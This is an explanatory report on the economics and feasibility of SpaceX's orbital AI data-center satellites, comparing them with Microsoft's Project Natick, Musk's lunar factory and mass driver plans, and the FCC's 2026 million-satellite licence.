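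A third figure, "almost three times" the cost on the ground, has circulated since earlier in the year, but it probably leaves out the cost of the chips. *Why the economics of orbital AI are so brutal*, a TechCrunch article, reported Andrew McCalip's estimate of $42.4 billion for a gigawatt in orbit. If that is almost three times the ground cost, the ground cost must be about $15 billion, which is close to Epoch AI's figure for everything except the computers. Adding $30 billion of chips to both sides would cut the ratio to about 1.6.

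### The other published estimates

Nishball and colleagues give the highest current ratio of orbital to ground costs. They priced a small satellite with 16 Nvidia B300 GPUs, launched in 2026. The satellite and its computers would cost $4.1 million, including $1.6 million for launch. The same computers on the ground would cost $1.4 million with their share of a building. Allowing for spares and interruptions, they estimate that an hour of one GPU's work would cost $10.91 in orbit and $2.49 on the ground.

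They expect the gap to shrink to about 30% by the early 2030s and disappear around 2040. They already assume in that forecast that engineers will solve the radiation and repair problems, and that launches, solar panels and radiators will get much cheaper. In a second scenario, based on Musk's view that data centers on the ground will become much harder and more expensive to build, costs are nearly equal by the early 2030s.

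Forethought is more optimistic. It estimates that a gigawatt of computing in orbit would cost $48.2 billion over five years with launches at $250 per kilogram, $35.0 billion at $100 and $30.3 billion at $50, compared with $36.8 billion to $42.5 billion on the ground. The cheaper orbital cases also assume lighter equipment, so the lower launch price doesn't explain all of the drop in cost.

Forethought includes 38% more solar panels, radiators and launches to make up for failed chips. But it assumes that companies on the ground would buy as many replacement chips, which favors orbit more than the figures Nishball and colleagues use, 20% in orbit and 5% on the ground. Its $100 case also leaves only $9.4 billion for everything except the computers, including satellites and launches. SpaceX might keep costs that low through mass production, as it did with Starlink, but nobody has yet built this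 kind of satellite in large numbers.

Turyshev's test leaves out the chips and asks how much a company could afford to spend on each kilogram:

(launch cost per kg + satellite cost per kg) × kg per kW ≤ ground cost per kW

He uses 40 kilograms per kilowatt and a ground cost of $10,000 to $40,000 per kilowatt. To match that, the launch and the satellite together must cost no more than $250 to $1,000 per kilogram. Epoch AI's ground cost of $14 billion per gigawatt puts the limit at $350 per kilogram. If AI1 is as light as SpaceX says, the limit rises to about $980, so the result depends heavily on the satellite's finished weight. The test compares only initial costs, but the company would have to buy a third set of satellites while the building on the ground was still standing.

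The $200 per kilogram often quoted as the point where orbit becomes competitive comes from a much narrower comparison, which sets launch costs against power bills and leaves out the cost of building satellites. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues at Google calculated that at this price, launching a satellite similar to Starlink's would cost about $810 per kilowatt of power for each year of the satellite's life. US data centers spend $570 to $3,000 a year on electricity for each kilowatt they use. With van Berkel's electricity costs, launch costs and power bills would match at about $150 per kilogram.

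TechCrunch put today's Starlink satellites at $14,700 per kilowatt and said this included the cost of buying and maintaining them. That is about 18 times $810, and a launch price of $3,600 per kilogram is also 18 times one of $200. So the $14,700 probably covers only the launch, and the full cost would be higher.

Van Berkel considered $2 billion per gigawatt a modest launch cost. But that figure assumes SpaceX's target weight and a future launch price, and he didn't add up the cost of the satellites. His paper supports the claim that launch could become a small expense, but it doesn't show that computing in orbit would be cheaper overall.

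The bank BNP Paribas was more cautious. It estimated that launching 1 GW at current prices would cost more than $100 billion, compared with $35 billion to $50 billion for an entire data center on the ground, according to SatNews (2026).

| Estimate | Orbit compared with the ground | What orbit needs to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Nishball and colleagues | More than 4 times in 2026, 1.3 times by the early 2030s | Cheaper launches, panels and radiators, by about 2040 |
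| Wood Mackenzie | More than 3 times | Costs 70% lower |
| BCG | 2.5 to 3 times now, 1.1 to 1.8 times later | Doesn't break even in any of its scenarios |
| BNP Paribas, in SatNews | More than twice, for launch alone | Launch below about $300 per kilogram |
| Forethought | 0.7 to 1.3 times, depending on launch price | Launch at about $100 per kilogram |
| *The $200/kg Threshold* | No single ratio | Launch at roughly $50 to $150 per kilogram |
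| Turyshev | No single ratio | Launch and satellite together at $250 to $1,000 per kilogram |
| Agüera y Arcas and colleagues | Launch roughly equal to ground electricity | Launch at $200 per kilogram, for that comparison only |

Most estimates that cover the full cost and assume cheap future launches put computing in orbit between about 20% cheaper and 50% more expensive than on the ground, a narrower range than in the headlines. A launch price of about $100 per kilogram is a more realistic target for matching ground costs than $200, but even that wouldn't be enough if the satellites were heavy or the chips failed early.

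Forethought said in May 2026 that computing in orbit could compete with the ground on cost within three to five years, or by 2029 to 2031, if Starship stayed on schedule. Musk forecast that it would happen sooner, in 2028 or early 2029. At 100 tons a flight, SpaceX would have to use each Starship about 15 to 18 times to bring launch costs down to $100 per kilogram, and it has not yet flown the same upper stage twice.

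## What does Microsoft's undersea data center show?

Between 2015 and 2020, Microsoft tested sealed data centers on the seabed to see whether computers could run for years with nobody on site. The experiment, Project Natick, worked well, but Microsoft never turned it into a business. On the day news broke that SpaceX had filed for its IPO, Reuters published an article comparing the satellite plan to Natick.

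### The two test vessels

The idea came from Sean James, a Microsoft employee who had served on US Navy submarines and knew that complex electronics could survive under water. He proposed it in an internal paper in 2013, and the project began the following year. By putting computers in the sea, Microsoft hoped to cool them cheaply and bring them closer to the half of the world's population that lives near a coast.

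Microsoft also wanted to build faster. Data centers on land have to be adapted to their sites, but a factory could make identical vessels for the seabed. Microsoft described this as replacing a construction project with a manufacturing one. The same change is part of the case for satellites.

The first vessel, *Leona Philpot*, weighed 17 metric tons but had only about as much computing power as 300 desktop PCs. In August 2015, the team lowered it into about 30 feet of water off California, where it ran for 105 days. A diver checked on it once a month. The vessel had no leaks or hardware failures, according to Data Center Frontier's *Microsoft’s Undersea Data Center*, and the team used it for live work from Microsoft's Azure cloud service.

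The second vessel, *Northern Isles*, was a full-size data center module about as big as a shipping container. Most of the details below come from Microsoft's *Project Natick* fact sheet.

| Feature | *Northern Isles* |
|---|---|
| Location | Off Orkney, Scotland, 117 feet (36 meters) down |
| Time on the seabed | June 1, 2018 to July 9, 2020 |
| Computers | 864 servers in 12 racks, without GPUs |
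| Power | 240 kilowatts, from the Orkney grid |
| Atmosphere inside | Dry nitrogen at normal air pressure |
| Planned time without maintenance | Up to five years |

Fans and seawater pipes carried heat away from the servers. When a server failed, the team switched it off and left it in place. More than 18 groups inside Microsoft used the servers, which later ran computations for COVID-19 research.

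### Six failures at sea, eight on land

Microsoft also ran a comparison group of servers in an ordinary data center. DCD's *Microsoft confirms Project Natick underwater data center is no more* gives the raw numbers.

| | Servers | Failures | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the seabed | 855 | 6 | 0.7% |
| On land | 135 | 8 | 5.9% |

The failure rate on land was 8.4 times the rate at sea, which matches Microsoft's claim that servers failed one-eighth as often at sea. DCD counts nine fewer servers at sea than Microsoft does, but this barely changes the result.

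The ratio is very uncertain because only 14 servers failed in total, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 3 to 24. If four of the eight failed servers on land had survived, the ratio would have been about four. But luck is unlikely to explain the whole difference. If servers were equally likely to fail in both places, the chance of eight or more of the 14 failures happening in the small group on land would be less than 1 in 5,000.

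It's harder to tell what made the difference, because Microsoft tested only one full-size vessel and changed several things at once. Its engineers suspected that it helped to use nitrogen, which is less corrosive than oxygen, and to have no people inside bumping into equipment. DCD also mentions the steady temperature of the sea. A company could fill a data center on land with nitrogen and keep people out, so the result supports sealing a data center more than it supports putting one underwater.

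SpaceX's satellites may get the same benefit, because they also wouldn't have damp air or technicians disturbing the hardware. In Meta's Llama 3 training run, GPUs failed at a rate of about 9% a year. If sealing cut that rate as much as it seemed to for Natick's servers, only about 5% of a satellite's GPUs would fail in five years. SpaceX could then buy 5% spare chips instead of 20%. With launches at $200 per kilogram, that would save about $4.5 billion per gigawatt and almost close the cost gap with data centers on the ground.

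That is a hopeful calculation, though. Natick's servers had no GPUs, and they never went through a rocket launch or years of radiation.

### Why Microsoft stopped

In 2020, Microsoft described undersea data centers as "logistically, environmentally and economically practical". Ben Cutler, who led Project Natick, said that in his economic model they at least matched data centers on land if few enough servers failed, and that considerably fewer had failed in the vessel than the model allowed.

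Microsoft still didn't build any more. In 2024, Noelle Walsh, the head of its cloud operations, told DCD, "I'm not building subsea data centers anywhere in the world." She said the project had worked and that Microsoft would use what it had learned elsewhere. She didn't say exactly why the project ended, only that the company's research had become more focused. In a separate statement, Microsoft said it would keep using Natick as a "research platform".

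Commentators suggested the vessels were too hard to repair and upgrade. Mark Seymour, an engineer at Cadence Design Systems, said in ITPro's *Microsoft scrapped its 'Project Natick' underwater data center trial* that the sea was attractive for cooling but made it harder to keep up with a fast-changing industry. Cutler had earlier dismissed concerns about servicing, according to *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026), a study of whether countries could hide AI computers under water.

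Joe Brock, the Reuters journalist who compared Natick with SpaceX, had better evidence from two unnamed people with knowledge of the project, who told him that customers weren't interested and the economics didn't work. Undersea data centers cost more than those on land. Mass production might have made them cheaper, but reaching that scale would have taken tens of billions of dollars. Customers preferred ordinary data centers because upgrades were cheaper and faster.

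Microsoft didn't confirm this account, but the account is consistent with Walsh's remark that the technology worked. It is harder to reconcile with Microsoft's optimism in 2020 about costs. Cutler may have assumed mass production in the model, or the model may have shown only that failed servers wouldn't make the project too expensive.

### Undersea data centers since Natick

A Chinese company, Highlander, has continued with the idea. It ran its first tests in 2021 and sank a commercial module off the island of Hainan in 2023. Computing, a technology news site, reported that Highlander planned to install 100 modules within five years. Highlander added the second, with about 400 servers, in February 2025. ITPro wrote in 2024 that 100 were already under water, apparently mistaking Highlander's target for the number it had installed.

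Highlander's newer data center, off Shanghai, began operating in May 2026 and gets more than 95% of its electricity from an offshore wind farm. It was using 2.3 megawatts that month, nearly ten times as much as *Northern Isles*, and Highlander plans to expand it to 24 megawatts. Part of the structure stays above the water, which may make it easier to service.

Undersea data centers are still in use, but on a very small scale. The Shanghai site uses about as much power as 19 AI1 satellites would, or a quarter of 1% of what Colossus II can draw. Teague and colleagues found no other company running undersea data centers commercially. One American startup, NetworkOcean, wanted to test a capsule in San Francisco Bay, but two California agencies pointed out that it lacked the necessary permits.

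Moving a data center off land doesn't remove the need for permits or prevent opposition. Another American company, DeepGreen, applied to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission in 2026 to develop two undersea data centers (TechSpot, *Underwater data centers are heading for waters that endangered whales call home*, 2026). The sites are in Maine and Alaska, and critics say the projects could endanger whales (Blake, *AI firms want to build underwater data centers*, 2026). The commission accepted public comments until November 2 (Boettger, *Updates on DeepGreen's underwater data center project*, 2026).

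### How well does the comparison with SpaceX hold up?

Five data center specialists told Brock that Natick was a cautionary tale for SpaceX. Both projects depend on sealed units that are expensive to put in place and that nobody can expand, repair or upgrade afterwards. Roy Chua, who founded the research firm AvidThink, expected these problems to be worse in space. Tim Farrar, a satellite industry analyst, said that even if such a project worked, the question was whether it made more sense than building on the ground.

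| | *Northern Isles* | AI1, as planned |
|---|---|---|
| Power for the computers | 240 kW | 120 kW on average |
| Racks | 12 | 1 |
| Cooling | Seawater | 110-square-meter radiator |
| Source of power | Cable from shore | Its own solar panels |
| Placement | By barge, in a day | By rocket |
| After about five years | Raise it and install new computers | Replace the whole satellite |

Cooling is much harder for SpaceX. About 12 liters of seawater a second could absorb all the heat from *Northern Isles* while warming by only 5°C. AI1 would produce half as much heat but need a large radiator. SpaceX argued in its S-1 that radiative cooling has "no operating costs", unlike air or liquid cooling (quoted in Washington Technology's *Data centers in space may sound wild*, 2026). But Natick's first vessel used only 3% of its power for cooling, so radiative cooling would save little by comparison.

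An undersea data center is also easier to repair than a satellite. Raising *Northern Isles* took a full day and unusually calm water, but engineers could then slide out the racks and examine the servers that had failed. Microsoft planned to refill each vessel with new computers every five years and keep using it for at least 20. SpaceX couldn't refill a satellite or keep it in use that long. A dead satellite is also more dangerous than a dead vessel on the seabed. The satellite cataloger Jonathan McDowell told Scientific American that even a very low failure rate would leave a large number of "space mines".

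The argument about upgrades is weaker. Brock noted that AI chips improve every year, while SpaceX might replace a satellite only every five to seven years. But companies often keep chips on the ground for about five years too, although they can replace them sooner.

Sealed data centers have more trouble with training. Teague and colleagues studied what it would take to train a large AI model under water on 100,000 GPUs. They thought engineers could supply enough power and cooling, but technicians would have to tend the network constantly, often cleaning optical connectors or unplugging them and plugging them back in. A nitrogen atmosphere doesn't prevent these faults. They concluded that such a project would make sense only for a government trying to hide its computers. SpaceX mostly avoids this problem by starting with inference.

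The comparison favors SpaceX most on power. *Northern Isles* took its electricity from the local grid, and Microsoft left running a vessel directly on wind or tides for later research. Microsoft's customers would have had to pay more for a data center that still needed a grid connection. AI1 would make its own electricity at a time when many AI companies can't get enough of it, which gives customers a reason to pay extra that Natick's customers didn't have. If power becomes easier to get on the ground, though, SpaceX's customers could lose interest too.

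Putting the computers in place would also cost a lot. Two AI1 satellites would match the power of *Northern Isles*. At the $2,700 per kilogram usually quoted for a Falcon 9, launching them would cost about $9 million, more than the roughly $7 million of computing hardware on board. At $200 per kilogram, the launch would cost $0.7 million. SpaceX has an advantage in deployment because it owns its rockets, while Microsoft had to hire a naval shipbuilder and a marine contractor.

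Natick provides no evidence about how well chips would withstand radiation in orbit. The seawater above *Northern Isles* shielded its servers better than a data center's roof would have, while AI1's chips would be exposed to far more radiation than chips on the ground.

The biggest difference between the projects is scale. Microsoft had talked about linking a dozen or more vessels to run all of its Azure services, but it stopped after one full-size vessel. A million AI1 satellites would use as much power as 500,000 of those vessels. Mass production might have cost Microsoft tens of billions of dollars. SpaceX raised $86 billion in its IPO, and Musk can decide how to spend it. SpaceX may therefore get much further than Microsoft did, even if its customers are as reluctant as Microsoft's.

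The AI1 prototypes planned for 2027 would put SpaceX at roughly the stage Microsoft reached in 2018. If they run well for two years, SpaceX will have solved some harder engineering problems than Microsoft did, but it will still have to show that customers will pay for the result.

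## Why does Musk want a factory on the Moon?

Musk wants to build AI satellites on the Moon because he thinks there is a limit to how many SpaceX can launch from Earth. He hopes rockets will one day put as much as a terawatt (1,000 GW) of AI computing into orbit each year. To go beyond that, he wants factories on the Moon that make satellites mostly from lunar soil, and an electric launcher called a mass driver to throw them into space.

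### From Mars to the Moon

For most of its history, SpaceX's long-term goal was to settle Mars. In May 2025, Musk still planned to send 500 landers there in 2033. He mentioned a Moon base only as one of the "cool things" SpaceX could do along the way, according to The Space Review's *Musk’s Moon mania* (2026).

On February 8, 2026, Musk announced on X that SpaceX had shifted its focus to a "self-growing city" on the Moon. *Musk Embraces the Moon* (2026) reproduces his reasons. SpaceX can launch to the Moon every ten days and arrive in two days, while trips to Mars can start only every 26 months and take six months. Musk thought a lunar city might take less than ten years and a Martian one more than 20. He still wanted to start on Mars in five to seven years.

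The Space Review pointed out that the Moon has always been quicker to reach than Mars, so travel time doesn't explain why Musk changed his mind in 2026. AI is a better explanation, because his merger memo had given the Moon a commercial purpose six days earlier. NASA, which is paying SpaceX $2.9 billion to develop a lunar lander, had also asked for faster progress. Starship was late too, as Musk had planned to send five of the rockets to Mars in 2026, but Starship had suffered several catastrophic failures, according to Scientific American's *Elon Musk says SpaceX will prioritize a city on the moon* (2026).

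Musk also has a personal stake in the lunar plan, because some of the shares he hasn't yet earned depend on far more computing away from Earth than he expects to launch by rocket.

### The plan so far

| Date in 2026 | What Musk or SpaceX said |
|---|---|
| February 2, merger memo | Lunar factories and a mass driver could send 500 to 1,000 terawatts of AI satellites into deep space every year |
| February 11, xAI staff meeting | SpaceX would launch 100 to 200 GW a year from Earth, perhaps rising to a terawatt, then use the Moon to go further |
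| June 1, prospectus | Lunar production would enable a "petawatt-scale" constellation (a petawatt is 1,000 terawatts) |
| August 4, earnings call | Robots would help build the factories, and Starship would ultimately lift 10 million tons a year from Earth |

The August figure fits the February one. At SpaceX's target of 100 kilowatts per metric ton, a terawatt of satellites weighs 10 million tons.

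The lunar targets are much larger. By the same measure, 500 terawatts of satellites a year would weigh 5 billion tons, more than twice the weight of all the steel the world makes in a year. If each satellite weighed two tons, about the same as AI1, SpaceX would have to launch 80 every second. Even one terawatt a year would mean launching a satellite every six seconds.

### Why it is easier to leave the Moon

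The escape speed of a planet or moon, v, is the speed at which an object can coast away without falling back. Escaping takes ½v² of energy per kilogram.

| | Moon | Earth |
|---|---|---|
| Escape speed | 2.38 km/s | 11.2 km/s |
| Energy to escape, per kilogram | 2.8 megajoules (0.8 kWh) | 63 megajoules (17 kWh) |

Leaving the Earth therefore takes 22 times as much energy as leaving the Moon. *‘Pure insanity’* (Gerut, 2026) reports a similar figure from Jaret Matthews, who runs the lunar rover company Astrolab. The practical difference is even bigger, because a rocket also has to lift its own fuel, while a mass driver's power supply stays on the ground.

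A mass driver is a long track lined with electromagnets that switch on one after another, accelerating a carrier until it releases its load at the far end. In 1974, the physicist Gerard O'Neill proposed building one on the Moon to supply material for large space settlements.

This wouldn't work on Earth because of the air. At sea level, an object moving at even the Moon's escape speed would face more than 30 times atmospheric pressure and intense heat. The Moon has almost no air, so a satellite can leave a horizontal track at full speed and keep going as the ground curves away beneath it.

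The length of the track, L, depends on the acceleration, a:

L = v² / 2a

At 10 g, or ten times Earth's gravity, a is 98 meters per second squared, so the track would have to be 2,380² / (2 × 98), or about 29,000 meters long. The table gives other examples for a two-ton satellite, ignoring the weight of the carrier and any wasted energy.

| Acceleration | Track length | Time on the track | Average power |
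|---|---|---|---|
| 3 g | 96 km | 81 seconds | 70 megawatts |
| 10 g | 29 km | 24 seconds | 230 megawatts |
| 100 g | 2.9 km | 2.4 seconds | 2,300 megawatts |

Each launch uses about 1,600 kWh, roughly what an American home uses in two months. The hard part is delivering that energy within seconds. *Shielded dumbbell L5 settlement* (2020), a design study for a space colony, projects that the capacitors storing energy for each shot will be a major cost. A shorter track needs more power and puts more strain on the satellite. Satellites normally experience only a few g during a rocket launch, so AI1's folded panels and racks of chips would probably need a track tens of kilometers long.

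Engineers have studied launchers of about the right size. *Minimal mass design of a tensegrity tower for lunar electromagnetic launching* (2021) looks for the lightest structure that could support a launcher for 1,500-kilogram loads. But the launch speed is 2.2 km/s, slightly below the Moon's escape speed. According to *Launching mass from the Moon helped by lunar gravity anomalies* (2024), an object launched that slowly normally falls back to the Moon after one orbit unless it has its own engine.

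### Where the satellites would go

The lunar factory would do little for the million satellites SpaceX wants to put around the Earth. A satellite falling from the Moon to 1,000 km above the Earth would have to slow down by about 3 km/s to stay in orbit there, which is more than the speed it needed to leave the Moon.

Musk talks about deep space instead, where communication with Earth is harder. From the Moon's distance, a question and its answer would take 2.6 seconds to travel both ways. A laser beam would also spread to about 15 km wide over that distance, so a small telescope would catch very little of it. Satellites that far away would suit long computing jobs that exchange little data with Earth.

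### What lunar soil can supply

Lunar soil is more than 40% oxygen by weight, about 20% silicon and roughly 7% to 14% aluminum, with the most aluminum in the bright highlands. It also contains iron and titanium. A factory could use the silicon for solar cells and the metals for frames, radiators and wiring.

All of these elements are chemically bound in minerals, and separating them takes a lot of energy. Even with perfect recovery, a ton of aluminum would require at least seven tons of soil. Solar cells also need extremely pure silicon.

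Oxygen could be useful sooner, because it makes up more than three-quarters of the weight of Starship's propellant. The rest is methane, which contains carbon and hydrogen, both scarce on the Moon. There is ice near the poles, but not enough for long-term use as rocket propellant, according to *Shielded dumbbell L5 settlement*. The shortage is a good reason to prefer a mass driver to rockets.

SpaceX expects to make most of each satellite's mass on the Moon and to ship "chips and other lower mass elements" from Earth. The other elements would probably include coolant, plastics and some electrical parts. The prospectus also mentions making advanced chips on the Moon, presumably much later.

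Shipping even these lighter parts could use up the savings. A Starship headed for the Moon has to refuel in orbit 22 times, according to *SpaceX Starship Will Need To Re-Fuel 22 Times In Space* (Werner, 2026). Including the lander's own launch, one delivery would take 23 launches. If the lander carries 100 tons, sending one ton to the Moon takes as many launches as sending 23 tons to low Earth orbit. Building a satellite on the Moon would then save launches only if less than about 4% of its weight came from Earth, or 87 kilograms for a two-ton satellite. Bare chips could fit within that limit, but a complete computer rack weighs more than a ton. The limit would be higher if Starship needed fewer refuelings, or if the comparison were with launching from Earth to deep space instead of low Earth orbit.

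A lunar factory would also add little unless chip production grew far beyond Terafab's long-term goal, which is no more than the terawatt a year that Musk hopes to launch from Earth.

### What has to happen first

| Step | Progress by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Reach orbit and recover Starship's upper stage | Done, in September and November |
| Refuel one Starship from another | Not yet done |
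| Test the lunar landers in Earth orbit (Artemis III) | Planned for late 2027 |
| Land astronauts on the Moon (Artemis IV) | Planned for 2028 |
| Deliver cargo regularly | NASA has chosen companies to compete for the work |
| Build power and communications systems on the Moon | NASA plans this for 2029 to 2032 |
| Mine and refine soil on an industrial scale | Not started |
| Build the satellite factory and mass driver | No schedule |

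Refueling is the next big test. Tankers would have to dock with another Starship and transfer hundreds of tons of very cold methane and oxygen. Spacecraft have transferred ordinary propellants since 1978, but nobody has made a transfer like this, according to Space Daily's *The biggest unproven technology standing between Starship and Mars* (2026). SpaceX has moved about five tons between tanks inside a single ship.

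Werner's figure of 22 refuelings may change. In *Do we know how many Starship launches SpaceX will need*, Dinner (2026) reported that the number was still unknown and that SpaceX planned to refuel in two different orbits. The propellant slowly boils away, so the tanker launches can't be too far apart. If Starship launched every 46 days, the gap between its last two flights, 23 launches would take nearly three years.

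NASA's Artemis program, which aims to return astronauts to the Moon, has already changed its plans once this year. Artemis III was going to be the first landing, but NASA turned it into a test in Earth orbit and moved the landing to Artemis IV (Chandra, *Artemis Rewritten*, 2026). In October, NASA still aimed to land by the end of 2028 (Aviation Week, *NASA Updates Human Moon Mission Plans*, 2026). The landing may not use Starship, since NASA will choose between SpaceX's lander and Blue Origin's after testing them (CBS News, *NASA says Artemis program adjustments improve shot at 2028 moon landing*, 2026).

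The 2028 date looks optimistic. NASA's inspector general concluded that the new lunar spacesuit might not be ready until 2031, although its maker, Axiom, disagrees (*NASA Shares Early Planning for Artemis III*). NASA's safety panel has also warned about a "stacking of firsts", meaning that too many new things have to work on the same mission.

A late spacesuit may not delay the factory much, because Matthews expects robots to assemble and run it. Regular cargo flights matter more. On November 7, NASA picked SpaceX, Blue Origin and six other companies to compete for up to $10 billion of deliveries over the next decade (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Elon Musk wants to build AI satellite factories on the moon*). NASA also chose SpaceX for a 2028 launch of satellites that will test communications for the Moon base.

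Power is a bigger obstacle. Most of the Moon has about 14 days of sunlight followed by 14 days of darkness, so a factory there would need nuclear power or enormous batteries. Some high ground near the poles gets sunlight most of the time. The mass driver alone would need an average of about 0.9 GW to launch a terawatt of satellites a year, nearly as much as Colossus II can draw. Mining and refining would need much more. NASA has hired several companies to work on power for the base, but it is planning an outpost for astronauts, not heavy industry.

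Mining equipment would also have to survive temperatures from about −300°F to above the boiling point of water. Lunar dust is sharp and electrically charged, so it wears down machinery and sticks to solar panels.

### What the prospectus says

SpaceX lists a "lunar economy" among its growth strategies but gives no date for the factory or the mass driver. Its $28.5 trillion estimate of its potential market includes most of the world's digital economy but leaves out the Moon because the timing and scope are too uncertain.

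The obstacles include landing heavy equipment, generating and storing power, processing lunar material and keeping machines running. SpaceX says it must first prove that it can reliably extract water ice, and it warns in its risk factors that lunar industry depends on unproven technology.

SpaceX also hopes to export "rare materials" from the Moon for use in nuclear energy and quantum computing. In *Commercial Space Is Humming Along. Let's Get Ready For Hyperdrive*, Rob Meyerson (2026) takes this to mean helium-3, a possible fuel for fusion reactors. He welcomed the plan, but his own company, Interlune, wants to mine helium-3.

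Delays on the Moon shouldn't hold up the first AI satellites. They will launch from Earth into low orbits, which Starship can reach without refueling.

### What engineers think of the timetable

The engineers and founders who spoke to Gerut mostly thought the plan was possible. Jim Cantrell, who worked with Musk in SpaceX's early days and now runs Phantom Space, called it "pure insanity" but expected Musk to do it. He thought lunar factories were very feasible, though he wasn't sure he would live to see them. Ryan Westerdahl, a former SpaceX engineer who runs Turion Space, said Musk's forecasts are usually a few years too optimistic.

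These are friendly witnesses. Matthews also used to work at SpaceX, and his rover company would benefit from more activity on the Moon.

Robert Zubrin, an engineer who has long campaigned for settling Mars, called the change of priorities "a huge mistake". He argued that the Moon lacks the resources for a self-sustaining city, and he doubted that data centers in orbit or on the Moon could compete with those on Earth. The lack of resources is a stronger objection to a self-sustaining city than to a factory, which can import what it lacks.

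The factory seems likely to be delayed by more than a few years. NASA doesn't expect to finish building basic power and communications systems on the Moon until about 2032, and SpaceX would still have to develop mining, refining and robotic manufacturing on a scale nobody has tried there. SpaceX could move faster than NASA if it paid for its own base, but it would still need to refuel Starship in orbit first. The Space Review suggested that the satellite factories might be decades away, which is easier to believe than Musk's estimate of ten years for a whole city.

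## What have regulators allowed, and what harm could a million satellites do?

On November 25, 2026, the FCC gave SpaceX permission to launch up to a million data-center satellites, but for now SpaceX can use only orbits below 600 km. To go higher, it first has to give the FCC a final plan for getting rid of dead satellites. The FCC set aside objections about harm to astronomy and the environment because it considers those effects outside its powers.

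### From application to licence

The FCC accepted SpaceX's application for review on February 4, five days after SpaceX filed it. Objectors had until March 6 to respond, and the FCC approved the plan less than ten months after accepting it.

Approval for SpaceX's second-generation Starlink satellites has taken much longer. The company applied in 2020 to launch nearly 30,000 of them. The FCC approved 7,500 in 2022 and another 7,500 in January 2026, but put off deciding on the other 14,988, which were meant for orbits above 600 km, according to SatNews.

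| | What SpaceX asked for | What the FCC decided |
|---|---|---|
| Number of satellites | Up to a million | Up to a million |
| Altitude | 500 to 2,000 km | Six bands between 500 and 1,002 km |
| Orbits above 600 km | Permission from the start | Only after SpaceX submits a final debris plan |
| Disposal | Re-entry, or other orbits for some of the higher satellites | No decision yet on the other orbits |
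| Deadlines | None | Four, from 2033 to 2040 |
| Radio | Two frequency bands, without protection from interference | One band and half of the other, for backup and emergencies only |

The split at 600 km comes from GeekRadar's *SpaceX can put data centers in orbit* (2026), which describes the FCC's order in detail. Two of the six bands are entirely below that height, and the FCC accepted SpaceX's debris plan for them. The other four start at 686 km or higher. SpaceX's example layout is entirely above 600 km, so SpaceX can't yet launch any of the satellites in it.

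The first AI1 satellites could still launch on schedule if SpaceX keeps them just under 600 km. Boucher (2026) pointed out in *FCC clears SpaceX Starmind data centre satellites to fly* that this would put them slightly below some Canadian satellites.

The licence lasts 15 years from the date SpaceX certifies that its first satellite works, according to CircleID's *FCC Authorizes SpaceX's Million-Satellite Orbital Data Center Constellation*. If that happens in 2027, SpaceX will need to renew it in 2042, only two years after its deadline for finishing the constellation.

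| Deadline | Satellites that must be operating | New satellites needed per day since the previous deadline |
|---|---|---|
| November 25, 2033 | 1 | – |
| November 25, 2035 | 100,000 | 137 |
| November 25, 2038 | 500,000 | 365 |
| November 25, 2040 | 1,000,000 | 684 |

The last column excludes replacements for satellites that wear out. FCC rules normally give a company six years to deploy half of its constellation and nine years to finish, but SpaceX got 12 and 14 years. Meeting the second deadline would require about nine times as many satellites as SpaceX has in orbit now, within nine years.

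### Why ask for a million?

The number of satellites in a licence is a maximum, and a company loses little by requesting a high one. Getting approval for more satellites later can take years, as SpaceX found with Starlink. A high limit also leaves room to change the design, which SpaceX hadn't settled on when it applied.

The FCC sets deadlines and usually requires a surety bond to discourage companies from claiming frequencies they won't use. The bond costs a company money if it doesn't build what it promised. SpaceX asked to be excused from both the deadlines and the bond. It argued that it wasn't keeping anyone else out, because its satellites would communicate mostly by laser and it claimed no exclusive right to any orbit.

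Starlink's progress is a good reason to treat the million satellites as an upper limit. SpaceX plans 42,000 Starlink satellites, according to Smith (2026) in *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers*, but has only about 11,000 in orbit.

### What competitors and astronomers objected to

Amazon, which is building a rival to Starlink, called the application "a lofty ambition rather than a real plan" and asked the FCC to reject it. Amazon also warned that a "wall of satellites" would get in the way of other companies' launches.

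In its March reply, SpaceX accused Amazon of contradicting itself by calling the plan both unrealistic and a threat to competition. But both complaints could be true, because other companies may have to plan around a million licensed satellites even if SpaceX never builds most of them.

SpaceX had a better answer about launches. The new satellites would follow a limited number of rings, and SpaceX publishes its satellites' expected positions about once an hour, so other companies can time their rockets to pass between them. It says it has also moved Starlink satellites out of the way of Amazon's launches. But it has done this with about 10,000 satellites, and a million would leave fewer gaps.

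Five days after the petition, FCC chairman Brendan Carr replied on X that Amazon should focus on its own constellation, which was going to miss an FCC deadline by roughly 1,000 satellites. The criticism was fair but didn't address Amazon's objections, and Carr made it while the FCC was still taking comments on the case.

Viasat, another satellite internet company, feared radio interference if a million satellites all transmitted at once. SpaceX replied that each satellite would use radio only briefly, when its lasers failed. The FCC made this limit a condition of the licence and also requires SpaceX to stop any transmission that causes documented harmful interference. These conditions address most of Viasat's complaint about radio, but Viasat had also raised the risk of collisions.

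The American Astronomical Society objected to reflected sunlight, heat and stray radio signals from the satellites. After the FCC approved the plan, the society said it was "disheartened and dismayed".

### Why the FCC left out the environment

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires US agencies to study the environmental effects of major decisions before making them. Several groups asked the FCC to do this for SpaceX's satellites.

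SpaceX gave two reasons against an environmental review under NEPA. First, NEPA excludes activities whose effects are entirely outside US jurisdiction, and SpaceX argued that this covers everything satellites do in orbit and as they leave it. Second, the FAA and other agencies already review the effects of rocket launches.

The first argument is weak on the facts, however a court might interpret the law. Dead satellites would burn up in the atmosphere, sometimes over the United States, and working ones would appear in images taken by American telescopes. The second argument covers rockets but not what happens to the satellites after launch.

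Less than two months before granting SpaceX's licence, the FCC voted to exempt satellite licences from environmental review under the National Environmental Policy Act (SatNews, *FCC Votes to Exempt Satellite Licensing from NEPA Environmental Reviews*, 2026). According to Smith, the FCC said in its SpaceX decision that effects on the environment and astronomy were outside its jurisdiction. The American Astronomical Society replied that the FCC should consider them because no other licensing agency can.

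*FCC Approves One Million Musk Satellites* (Grossman, 2026) reports that the environmental law group Earthjustice accused the FCC of failing to consider the environmental effects. An astronomer writing in Deccan Chronicle's *Musk Gets Nod for 1 Million Satellites* (2026) partly blamed the Trump administration's disregard for environmental regulation. But the FCC took a similar position on Starlink before this administration, and SpaceX notes that a federal appeals court upheld that position.

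### Collisions

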